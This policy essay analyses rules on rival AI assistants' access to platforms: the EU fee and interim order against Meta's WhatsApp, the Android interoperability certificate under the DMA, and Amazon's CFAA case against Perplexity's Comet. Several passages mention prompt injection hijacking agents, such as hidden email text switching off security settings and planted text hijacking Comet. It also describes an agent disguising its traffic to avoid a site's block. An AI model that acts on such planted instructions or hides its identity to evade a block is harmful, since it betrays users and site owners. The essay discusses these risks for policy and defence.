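The fee ran from €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message, depending on the recipient's country. At ten replies a day, each user would cost an assistant's maker between about €15 and €40 a month. In early 2026 the cheapest paid Claude plan cost $20 a month, and ChatGPT had a free version. A company would have to charge its WhatsApp users far more than they would probably pay, while Meta AI was free in the same app.

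Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, also said that the fee was not economically sustainable for competitors, so in practice only Meta's assistant had access (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). Schrepel reports that the Commission called the fee "equivalent to a refusal to provide access" in its decision.

A fee can exclude rivals even if it formally applies to everyone. If Meta had charged Meta AI the same rate, it would only have moved money from one part of the company to another. A better check is whether Meta AI could have paid the fee as an independent company. It probably could not have, because Meta told investors in April 2025 that it expected to spend at least a year building the assistant's audience before focusing on revenue.

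Meta argued in its defence that the Commission was forcing it to subsidise large companies. In April, a spokesperson said that a small French bakery taking croissant orders on WhatsApp would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI" (*EU warns Meta on WhatsApp AI fee policy*). In June, Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

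This argument has some merit, because an assistant that sends millions of free replies and buys few other messages uses capacity that somebody else pays for. But Meta chose to make service messages free, and the bakery's replies to its customers were free too. Interaction also told the Italian authority that Meta was being paid for the messages Poke used. The objection to subsidising giants doesn't apply to Interaction or Elcano. Charging only for messages above a free allowance would have made OpenAI pay and spared most start-ups.

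The Commission's choice of a price of zero is open to criticism as well. Schrepel compared 73 cases about access to a dominant company's facilities and found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set the price at nothing. The decision also leaves open what fee would be lawful. Before November 2024 chatbots had paid and Luzia had grown, which suggests that some fee is compatible with competition. (The old fee may have hurt too, since Elcano tried to move its users elsewhere in 2024, though its reasons for doing so are not on record.)

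### What would have made the capacity reason credible

Meta held all the relevant data. The most useful figures would have compared chatbots with other businesses on the same interface: messages per user, share of traffic at the busiest times, delays or failures they caused, and the cost of adding capacity. Internal warnings written before October 2025 would have helped show that engineers, rather than the team promoting Meta AI, had asked for the change. Meta could have given the Commission commercially sensitive figures in confidence.

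Rival assistants stayed on WhatsApp in Italy and Brazil, so Meta's claim that chatbots strain its systems could be checked there. OpenAI said that Italy had more ChatGPT users on WhatsApp, on average, than any other country, which makes it a good place to look for signs of overload. The comparison is imperfect, since traffic that is manageable from two countries might be too much from the whole world. But Meta could have published figures from both countries, and by April its public argument had moved from strain on its systems to who should pay. The two arguments are compatible, because extra capacity costs money, but the second supports charging a fee rather than imposing a ban.

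A limit on volume would have suited the problem better. Meta could have capped the number of replies an account may send per hour, slowed the heaviest accounts at busy times, and applied the cap to shops' support bots as well as to ChatGPT. This would hardly have affected a small assistant such as Poke. Meta AI's traffic would also have had to count toward the cap wherever it used the same servers.

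If Meta preferred to charge, it could have set a fee that covered the cost of carrying a message plus a reasonable return, using a calculation that a regulator could check. Meta's rates varied with where the recipient lived, and the highest was 2.7 times the lowest. A server presumably does much the same work for a message to any country, so the rates seem to reflect what Meta thought each market would bear. That is normal commercial pricing, but it doesn't support a claim about capacity.

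### A first view, under appeal

Nobody has yet made a final finding that Meta broke the law. The Commission may impose interim measures when there appears "at first sight" to be an infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Italian order also rests on a summary examination. Ribera said in June that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes, but that the main investigation would consider all its arguments. The Commission's full decision, published on 20 October, provisionally rejected the claim that technical pressures justified exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

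Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May confirmed that it appealed in August to the General Court, the EU's lower court. Such appeals can succeed. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within months in 2001, and the Commission eventually withdrew them. After the five-day deadline had passed, Steptoe also noted that there was no public confirmation that Meta had restored access.

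The appeal may depend largely on how much rivals need WhatsApp. Steptoe expected the main case to depend on whether the interface is indispensable to them. The full decision, however, is the first from the Commission to rely on the Android Auto judgment, which dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms built for other companies to use. If the courts agree, Meta's argument that chatbots can reach users in other ways will matter much less, though it will still be relevant to how much harm the ban did.

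The decision also holds that a dominant company that has voluntarily opened such a platform can't later argue that access would weaken its incentive to invest. This is sensible for companies like Elcano, which built a business on Meta's invitation, but it could make other platforms slower to open up. A platform testing outside agents would be wise to publish the limits at the start, including how long the trial will last, how much traffic it can carry and how the price will change if traffic exceeds that. Meta had set no such limits in October 2025, when it gave existing assistants three months to leave.

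## Operating system integrity and who certifies: AI assistants on Android

A phone's operating system can limit an AI assistant more tightly than a messaging service such as WhatsApp can, because it controls which apps can hear the user's voice, read the screen, and keep working when the screen is off. Apple and Google own the two main phone operating systems, and each also makes an assistant. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives other companies' assistants a right to the same features, but the system's owner may limit that right to protect the system's integrity. In July 2026 the European Commission set out how this applies to Android and allowed Google to require a certificate from outside assistants before they use the most sensitive features. Much of the argument since then has been about who should issue the certificate.

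### The duty and its exception

The DMA binds gatekeepers, the large platforms that the Commission has designated because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Android has been on the list since September 2023. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies, free of charge, effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that its own services use through the operating system. (Interoperability means that products from different makers can work together.)

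The Commission can enforce this duty without showing that a refusal harmed competition, so it skips most of the steps in a competition case. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that antitrust enforcement can take a decade to produce remedies. Under the DMA, the Commission can spell out a gatekeeper's duties in a specification proceeding, which it must finish within six months (European Commission, *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, 2026). The result is binding but carries no fine, because the proceeding does not decide whether the company has broken the law.

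Under the one exception in Article 6(7), a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. The gatekeeper must duly justify these measures, so it bears the burden throughout. In the American case over the App Store, Epic had to prove that a milder system would work virtually as well as Apple's, whereas under Article 6(7) Apple would presumably have to show that it would not.

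### How the Apple decision read "integrity"

The Commission set out its reading of the exception in March 2025, in a specification decision on how iPhones work with other makers' connected devices. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on the later Android decision, quotes the main passages. The Commission held that integrity is narrower than security or privacy. Lawmakers had considered and rejected letting gatekeepers cite cyber security and the protection of users' data.

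If a headphone maker's software lets malware rewrite part of the iPhone's system, it damages the system's integrity. An app that sells its users' diaries to advertisers does not damage the system, so on this reading Apple can't use the exception to keep it out, and the app is a matter for data protection law. The Hilti judgment similarly left dangerous nails to the British authorities. This reading stops a company from policing its own competitors, but authorities usually act after the harm, and an assistant can empty a mailbox in seconds. The line between harming the user and harming the system is also harder to draw for agents than for headphones. If hidden text in an email makes an assistant turn off a security setting, the attack has arguably compromised both.

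The Commission also held that a gatekeeper can't justify a restriction by arguing that outsiders can't be trusted because they are not the gatekeeper. It reasoned that trust is a subjective judgement under the gatekeeper's exclusive control, which nobody else can verify. The gatekeeper may not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7) either.

A rule against refusing a rival on a bare claim of distrust is a good guard against pretext, since any company can make that claim. But the rule still allows refusals based on evidence that an outsider can check. For example, a record showing that a maker left a known flaw open for six months would be a sound reason to refuse that maker until it fixes the flaw.

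### What Gemini could do and other assistants could not

About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), many of the features that make an assistant useful on those devices were available almost exclusively to Google's own assistant, Gemini. The decision of 16 July 2026 opens 11 of them to other assistants.

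| What the assistant needs | Feature | May Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| To respond when called | Long press on the home button | No |
| | Wake word, such as "Hey Google" | No |
| To remember and perceive | Data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence (unprompted suggestions) | Yes |
| | Live microphone, camera, screen and speaker feeds | No |
| To act | Structured integration with apps | Yes |
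| | Screen automation | Yes |
| | Control of system settings | Yes |
| To run | Google's AI models on the phone | No |
| | The assistant's own models on the phone | No |
| | Background execution | No |

Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features because it lists integration with Google's own services separately, while the Commission's list covers Google apps such as Gmail under structured integration.

An AI assistant can act in Android apps through structured integration or screen automation. With structured integration, an app's developer publishes a set of commands, such as "send a message" or "create a note", and the assistant calls the one it needs. Android's system for this is App Functions. With screen automation, the assistant uses the app's interface as a person would. Android's version, Computer Control, does this in a separate virtual window, so an assistant can read the user's shopping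 list, open the supermarket's app and order each item while they do something else. Google had reserved Computer Control for its own services.

Structured integration, where it exists, is safer than screen automation because the assistant can issue only the commands the developer chose to offer, rather than press any button the user could. But without screen automation, an assistant can do little in an app whose developer hasn't published commands. A rival limited to structured integration would therefore fall behind Gemini in many apps, however good its model was.

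**Remembering and perceiving.** A phone holds a lot of data that an assistant could use as memory. Through a system called AppSearch, Google's services can search data from different apps together instead of app by app. If a partner texts the user to ask for her flight number, an assistant with this access can find it in her email. Context-aware intelligence also lets an assistant follow what is on the screen and make suggestions without a request, as Google's Magic Cue does. Apps still choose what to store centrally, and the user chooses which assistants may see it.

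**Running in the background.** Google must now apply transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory rules to background work, such as a nightly fare check, so that other apps get the same access as its own. Battery drain is a real reason to limit such work, and under these rules Google could cap the energy that any assistant uses overnight, as long as Gemini had the same cap.

Google must provide all of this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. It may not add unnecessary settings or friction, or limit a feature to the user's default assistant. If it adds a function to one of the 11 features, other companies must get the function at the same time as Google's own services. Google must deliver the measures in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

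### The certificate for five features

The five features marked "yes" in the table are "restricted features". Google may limit them to companies that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. Its conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and it may not add commercial ones. As Wolters Kluwer describes them, the criteria concern three things:

- **Function.** The assistant needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it.
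- **Risk.** It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".
- **The developer.** The company must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have processes for monitoring its assistant's resilience.

The scheme works in stages:

1. Google publishes draft terms by 1 February 2027, and other companies and the Commission comment on them.
2. It publishes the final terms by 1 May 2027 and starts accepting applications that day.
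3. The developer applies to Google or to an independent certifier.
4. The assessment must be finished within four weeks of the application's arrival.
5. Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it holds a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause severe and immediate harm to users.
6. The developer can take a disputed decision to an appeal body.

Services other than AI assistants can request access through a separate process.

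Google and its critics disagree about how much power this leaves the company. In August, two Google security executives objected that an app could get a certificate from an outside certifier without any oversight by Google or phone makers (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026, *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*). They want Google to have the final say on approval, suspension and revocation. Wolters Kluwer reads the measures as already letting Google approve the certifiers, revoke certificates and appoint the appeal body. Both accounts could be right about approval, since Google could choose the certifiers without reviewing each assistant they pass, but they are hard to reconcile on revocation. If Wolters Kluwer is right, Google already has two of the three powers it is asking for.

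Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that Google must let users bypass certification and grant even screen automation to any app, which they call a gift to scammers. The Commission's explanation of the decision doesn't mention a bypass. If there is one, certification mainly warns users about uncertified apps rather than blocking them. Rivals would lose less by failing certification, but it would also do less to protect a victim whom a scammer is coaching through the steps. A one-day delay before the bypass takes effect would disrupt many such scams and barely inconvenience a user who plans to keep the assistant for years. The warning's wording would matter too, because Google would have the same reason to make it scary that Apple had in the Epic case.

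Their strongest complaint is about live feeds. Google may ask for a certificate before an assistant searches stored app data, but not before it receives a continuous feed from the microphone, camera or screen. The Commission answers that outsiders must follow the same rules on user consent and awareness as Google. That may be enough for a microphone if the phone shows clearly that it is on. It is less convincing for the screen, which can show a bank balance one minute and a private message the next. It is hard to see why Google may require a certificate to search stored messages but not to view the same messages live.

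### What changed after April

The Commission had published a stricter draft on 27 April.

| Point | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive features | All apps, for all uses | Certified services for five features |
| Who does the vetting | Neutral and independent third parties | Google and independent certifiers |
| Google's own services | Subject to the same vetting | The Commission speaks only of third parties needing certificates |
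| Disputes | An independent mechanism | An appeal body that Google appoints, on Wolters Kluwer's reading |
| Deadline | Early 2027 | August 2027, and August 2028 for simultaneous wake words |
| Google's progress reports | Public versions of all of them | Public versions of the final report on each feature, and of others if the Commission asks |
| Technical duties | Often access to a named kind of interface | More often an equivalent result |

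The third row is the most worrying. If Gemini doesn't have to take the test its rivals take, nobody will know whether it would pass. Google could resolve this by having one of the independent certifiers assess Gemini and publishing the result.

The Wolters Kluwer commentary criticizes the last two changes most, because they make it harder for outsiders to notice a violation. An outside developer can call a documented interface and compare what it does with what Google promised, but checking for an "equivalent result" takes repeated tests of how two assistants behave. The commentary describes this as a move from fire alarms, where the people affected alert the regulator, to police patrols, where the regulator must look for violations itself. The looser wording has an advantage, since a named interface could be obsolete by the time Android 18 arrives.

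### Apple's objections and its trusted agent

The April draft did not bind Apple, but Apple feared that the Commission would later apply the same measures to the iPhone. In its response to the draft, Apple (2026) argued that the Commission had reduced integrity protection to user consent. It cited a survey of 205 people about the permissions they would give AI agents. None chose appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much access. When an agent wrongly claimed to need certain data, 78.2% handed it over.

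This is Apple's best evidence because it measures the safeguard the draft relied on most. It also counts against consent screens on Apple's and Google's own assistants, so it supports firm limits on every assistant better than special limits on outside ones.

Apple also argued that opening wake words to every app would bring more abuse like a 2017 Burger King television advertisement, which used the phrase "OK Google" to set off viewers' Google Home speakers. But the advertisement used Google's own wake word, so the risk already exists. Another concern was that an app could lay a fake login page over a banking app. Apple's several examples of Android malware doing this show that the danger is real, but they predate the new measures, so they don't show how much the measures would add to it.

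Apple had a better argument about bad actors. It said the draft gave Google no apparent way to exclude a company it knew was breaking the law. It also pointed out that the draft limited vetting to apps from the Google Play store, although an app installed from elsewhere is just as dangerous. The July decision deals with the first problem, at least for restricted features, by letting Google suspend an assistant.

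Apple also objected to independent vetting, saying that if an outside certifier passed a harmful app, nobody would know whether to blame the certifier, the developer or the platform. Ordinary terms in the scheme could solve this by making the certifier responsible for careless testing and the developer responsible for what its assistant does.

Apple proposed a "trusted OS agent" instead. If a user asked ChatGPT to move her dentist's appointment, the April draft would let ChatGPT read and change the calendar directly. Under Apple's proposal, ChatGPT would pass the request to an agent inside the operating system, which would check it, decide how much calendar data ChatGPT needs, hide anything especially sensitive, ask the user to confirm if necessary, and make the change. Other assistants would still get equivalent interface elements and equivalent ways for the user to call them. Apple said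 developers would also have less to build, because the system's agent would turn a model's words into reliable actions.

The security advantage is real, because an attacker who hijacked ChatGPT could use it only to make requests, which the system could refuse. This resembles the NCSC's advice to let ordinary software set hard limits on what a model can do. But Apple describes its mediator as "AI-native", so it would probably run on a language model too, and an attacker might also trick that model. The mediator would need fixed rules behind it for actions such as payments.

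Sending rival assistants' requests through the system's own agent would also give a competitor control over them. Apple or Google could see what other assistants' customers ask for, and a rival could never do more than the system's agent allowed. If Siri had to use the same agent under the same limits, most of this objection would disappear, though the privacy concern would remain. Apple did not offer that. It said that developers should compete on the quality of their AI and not on privileged access to the system, which would be fair only if Siri gave up its privileged access too.

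### The gatekeeper as examiner

The opposite criticism is that the Commission conceded too much. Wolters Kluwer observes that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones that matter most to a rival, because they let an assistant perceive and act. A company could have its wake word and its place on the home button, but its assistant could do little for the user until the company passed the test.

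The scheme is also in tension with the Apple decision. In 2025 the Commission said that lawmakers had accepted only integrity as a justification, while the Android certificate also covers privacy and security. The Commission had told Apple that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7), but Google may now refuse assistants that fail its conditions. Judging whether a developer is keeping up with new vulnerabilities is also close to judging whether it can be trusted.

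According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than connected devices. If so, the concern is reasonable, because an agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can read a hostile email and act on it. It would still have been better to keep the 2025 rule that a justification must be verifiable and to write criteria that meet it. The Commission has promised to publish its full reasoning but had not done so when the commentary came out on 22 July, so the decision's critics had only the list of measures to work from.

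Google's position also has a weakness. On the day of the decision, Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argued that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers vet them. If a phone maker can vet an outside assistant well enough to give it deep access, outside assistants are not inherently unsafe, and a specialist laboratory could probably vet them too. Google could answer that a phone maker knows its own device and will hear from angry customers. But relying on phone makers' vetting limits users to the assistants their phone's maker has chosen to partner with.

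The certifiers' independence will need attention too. Twelve security specialists signed the post by Kleidermacher and Liderman, including people from the testing and certification companies DEKRA, Applus+, SGS and TrustCB. They are well qualified, and nothing suggests that they were insincere. But companies like these are natural candidates to become certifiers, and if Wolters Kluwer is right, Google will decide which ones to approve. A certifier might fear losing that approval if it fails too few of Google's rivals. If developers pay the certifier, it might also want to pass too many of them. A public body could avoid both pressures by doing the certifying itself.

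The worry is old. *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle is Over Who* (Free Software Foundation Europe, 2026) recalls that the Bell System once argued that other companies' devices would compromise the American telephone network. In 1968 the FCC rejected a blanket ban and let customers attach any device that did not harm the network.

### Which criteria an outsider could check

A developer that fails certification should be able to show a court or the Commission that Google applied its conditions wrongly. That is possible only if someone other than Google can repeat the assessment.

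| Criterion | Can an outsider check it now? | A version that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reasoning capabilities | Hardly, because nothing says how advanced | The assistant completes a published list of tasks |
| Hardened against key agentic risks | Only if Google names the attacks and the pass mark | Attacks succeed no more often than they do against Gemini on the same test |
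| Developer keeps up with vulnerabilities | Hardly | The developer fixes reported flaws within a stated number of days |
| Processes for monitoring resilience | The documents, but not whether anyone follows them | Dated records of past tests and of what the developer changed |
| Decision within four weeks | Yes, from the dates | No change needed |
| Evidence for a suspension | Only if Google shares it | The developer and its certifier receive the evidence on the day Google acts |

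The first criterion is probably there to keep out apps that aren't assistants. Apple had complained that a simple game could ask for control of other apps. But requiring "advanced reasoning" is a poor way to keep games out, since it doesn't measure safety and could exclude a modest assistant that does one job well, such as reading forms aloud to a blind user and filling them in.

The hardening criterion is the most important one and the easiest to repair. A laboratory that runs 300 independent attacks and sees none succeed can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, because an assistant with a 1% rate would fail at least once in 300 attacks about 95% of the time. A laboratory could run a test of that size within four weeks. The certifier would also have to choose attacks similar to those that real attackers use, and change them regularly so that developers don't train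 their assistants on the test. It would therefore be sensible to publish the method but keep the newest attacks secret. A second laboratory could still repeat the assessment confidentially.

Tying the pass mark to Gemini's score would also mean that Google could raise the standard for its rivals only by making its own assistant safer. A fixed limit that Google chose could be one that Gemini had never met.

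The four-week limit may prove weak because it runs from the arrival of the application, so a dispute about whether the application was complete could pause it. Updates are a bigger problem. The maker of an assistant may change the underlying model several times a year, and Gray Swan's results showed how much successive models can differ, so a certificate for the old model is little evidence of how the new one will perform. But if every new model had to wait four weeks, a rival would always be a month behind Gemini unless Google's updates waited too. A reasonable compromise would let a certified developer release an update at once, repeat the attack tests within days, and withdraw the update if the results were worse.

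### Google's appeal

Google said on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed both July decisions, the one on Android and another on sharing search data. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google filed the challenges at the EU's General Court, arguing that the orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users. An appeal doesn't by itself suspend a Commission decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

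The grounds challenge the Commission's reading of Article 6(7), under which integrity excludes privacy and most security. On that reading, Google's evidence about scams and spyware matters less in law than it does to users. The Commission has made its reading harder to defend by relying on privacy and security standards in its own certificate. The court could uphold the Android measures without deciding which reading is correct, because they leave Google with safeguards under either one.

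A gatekeeper can also comply by removing the feature from its own product. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google's Integration of Gemini* (2026) argues that the easiest way for Google to reach parity would be to withdraw Gemini's deep integration from the EU, and notes that Apple is leaving its new Siri AI out of iOS 27 there. The duty only requires equal treatment, so Google would satisfy it even if no assistant on the phone could order groceries. Users would lose Gemini's features without gaining anyone else's. Google would be worse off too, because a large share of Europe's phone users would have less reason to choose Gemini over an assistant that works just as well on an iPhone.

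## Whose permission counts: the user's or the platform's

A shop or bank can still refuse to serve an assistant that holds a certificate for Android. The customer has given the agent permission, but the owner of the site often has not. The customer can argue that if she may log in to a shop and buy a kettle, her software may do it for her. The owner can argue that the site runs on the owner's computers, and that letting a customer in doesn't oblige it to let in her agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first American appeals court to apply federal computer-access law to this conflict, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser.

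### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and its AI agent, which the court called the Assistant, is an optional feature. The law firm WSGR describes what happens when a user asks it to find a product on Amazon:

1. The browser loads a page from Amazon, as it would for any visitor.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
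3. The servers send back an instruction on what to do next on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping without ever contacting Amazon's servers, and the appeal came to depend on that detail.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon repeated this after the launch, tried technical blocks, sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued in November 2025. Perplexity accused Amazon of using "legal threats and intimidation to block innovation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

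Amazon gave two main reasons for objecting to Perplexity's Comet Assistant. The first was the security of customers' password-protected accounts. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Comet of disguising its traffic and sending account data to Perplexity. Amazon's second reason was that the Assistant made shopping worse for customers, because it might not find them the best price or product. According to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, Perplexity replied that Amazon was really worried that its customers would see fewer advertisements. Amazon disputed this.

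The security complaint is specific enough to test. A screenshot of a logged-in page can show a home address or a list of past orders, and Amazon can't protect that information once the screenshot reaches Perplexity. The complaint about the shopping experience is weaker, since a customer who dislikes the Assistant's choices can stop using it.

Perplexity's explanation is also plausible. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and a customer whose agent chooses a product may never see the sponsored listings. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep agents out as well as a security reason, and the two call for different remedies. Including less data in the screenshots would reduce the security risk, and a fee would compensate Amazon for lost advertising revenue.

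### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A company can sue if this causes it at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

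Chesney thought the question was close but found that the customers' permission was no substitute for Amazon's. Her ruling followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after it kept using Facebook through its users' accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises that case as establishing that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users willingly shared their log-in details, and that a company breaks the law if it carries on after a cease-and-desist letter.

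That rule gives the owner the final say and doesn't require a reason. If it applied to agents, Amazon could block Perplexity for safety, for advertising revenue or on a whim, and a false explanation would make no difference.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction on 17 March, and it never took effect. Perplexity then argued that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, while Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The ACLU and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute warned in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that a broad reading of the law would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools.

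At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He thought much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker said Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent (news report on Stockopedia).

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

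On 4 August the panel unanimously vacated the injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes Judge Milan Smith's opinion in detail. The panel found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. Following the Supreme Court, it took "access" to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers had never communicated with Amazon's, so they had not entered Amazon's system.

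Amazon could still argue that Perplexity accessed its computers through the Assistant. The panel answered that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool the customer was using. In the earlier case, Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly, and the court had focused on authorisation and assumed access.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so if Perplexity had broken it, customers who used the Assistant might have committed a crime by helping. The panel did not believe Congress intended this. It rejected the California claim for much the same reason, although California's law defines access more broadly.

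The argument about tools is less convincing than the argument about criminal liability, because calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. The customer asks for a kettle, but Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for finding and buying it, so in a sense both of them use it. Tung's analogy of the key described this well. But where a law is that unclear, there is a good case for not making criminals of ordinary shoppers.

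An injunction also requires that irreparable harm be likely, and the panel found Amazon's evidence of this weak. It regarded the worse shopping experience as an abstract harm and thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen. This seems a little too quick, because Amazon has to deal with the return when an agent buys the wrong product. The panel also found little evidence of a cybersecurity risk, but it was judging only what Amazon submitted and did not find that Comet was safe. Brave had already shown that planted text could hijack Comet. The panel thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

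### What it left open

The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only what "access" probably means under two computer-access laws, for one product and on an early record. It did not rule on whether Amazon's security reason was a pretext, and it did not need to, because its reading of "access" did not depend on whether Comet was dangerous or whether Amazon cared only about advertising.

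The result could also differ for other agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that a company might be liable if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Liability would then depend on engineering choices that customers never see. Two agents could buy the same kettle with the same permission, and only the one running in a data centre might break the law.

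Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service against its customers, as the panel noted in a footnote. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the data company hiQ as an example of how much contracts can achieve. The company persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not illegal access, but it later lost under LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

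In comments attached to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, notes that if the customer is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might sue the customer. He sees no easy answer. He thinks it would be bad if people had to check every site's terms before an ordinary visit, but he also asks why the law shouldn't support an owner who has clearly refused access. He says owners need that power against attackers, though he expects them to claim too much of it.

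Amazon is unlikely to sue many shoppers, but it could close their accounts. Shoppers might then lose their order history and subscriptions because Perplexity chose to ignore Amazon's refusal.

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for powerful and potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The August ruling, which sent the case back to Chesney's court, therefore stands.

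### Amazon's block on Muse

The ruling made it harder to sue a company whose agent gets past a block, but it did not require Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon went on blocking them. Meta launched its agent Muse in September. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse. When Meta refused, Amazon blocked Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency. Muse users who try to shop on Amazon see a message that the agent is not authorised.

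Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' log-in details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or who had made it. Meta said the AI model never sees a password, because a separate secure system stores it. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that these accounts partly conflict, but both could be true, because Meta can hold a customer's password without showing it to the model. That separation would protect the customer if planted text hijacked the model, but not if someone broke into Meta's password store.

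Because Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, Meta's machines presumably contact Amazon's directly, so the August ruling may not protect Meta if Amazon sues. Muse looks more like the software in the Power Ventures case, which Meta won when it was called Facebook.

Amazon has its own shopping agents, including the assistants Alexa and Rufus. In 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other companies' websites for customers in the Amazon app. Some small retailers complained in January 2026 that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon told them they could opt out.

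Alexa and Rufus work inside Amazon's own systems and don't send a customer's password or account pages to another company, which is a fair reason to exempt them from a rule about shared passwords. Buy for Me is harder to reconcile with Amazon's position. Amazon says that outside shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", yet it included some retailers in Buy for Me until they objected. Amazon could answer that it honours every refusal, which Perplexity did not do, but a retailer that has never heard of Buy for Me can't refuse it.

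In November the two companies were discussing an end to the block, and advertising and search had emerged as key issues (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). This supports the view that Amazon's motives are mixed, since an advertising deal wouldn't make stored passwords safer. It isn't conclusive, because the companies may have found the security questions easier to settle, or Meta may have raised advertising itself. The terms of any deal will be better evidence. If Amazon admits Muse in return for money or advertising and Muse still handles passwords the same way, security was probably a minor reason for the block.

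### Should an agent have to identify itself?

Perplexity declined to mark the Assistant's visits with a distinctive user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Identification does not itself restrict anyone, and it allows safeguards milder than a ban. A site that recognises an agent can cap its requests, ask the customer to approve its payments, log its orders, or suspend a version with a known flaw.

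When Brave found the flaws in Comet, a shop that recognised Comet's Assistant could have required confirmation for its purchases until Perplexity fixed the flaws. If a shop can't recognise agents, it has to guess which visitors are agents from behaviour such as typing speed, and may block people who use assistive software because of a disability.

But Amazon had said that a user-agent string would let it block the Assistant. Its terms also require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). An Assistant that followed these terms could have looked at kettles but not bought one from the user's account. For Perplexity, identifying the Assistant would therefore have helped Amazon enforce its ban, not served as an alternative to it.

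Perplexity's fear was reasonable, but its secrecy still caused problems. Sites that would have accepted the Assistant on certain conditions had no simple way to apply those conditions. Disguise also makes a legitimate agent look like a fraudster's, which encourages sites to use harsher filters. The FCC treated Comcast's secrecy as a sign that Comcast expected objections, and the same inference applies to Perplexity, although Perplexity already knew that Amazon objected.

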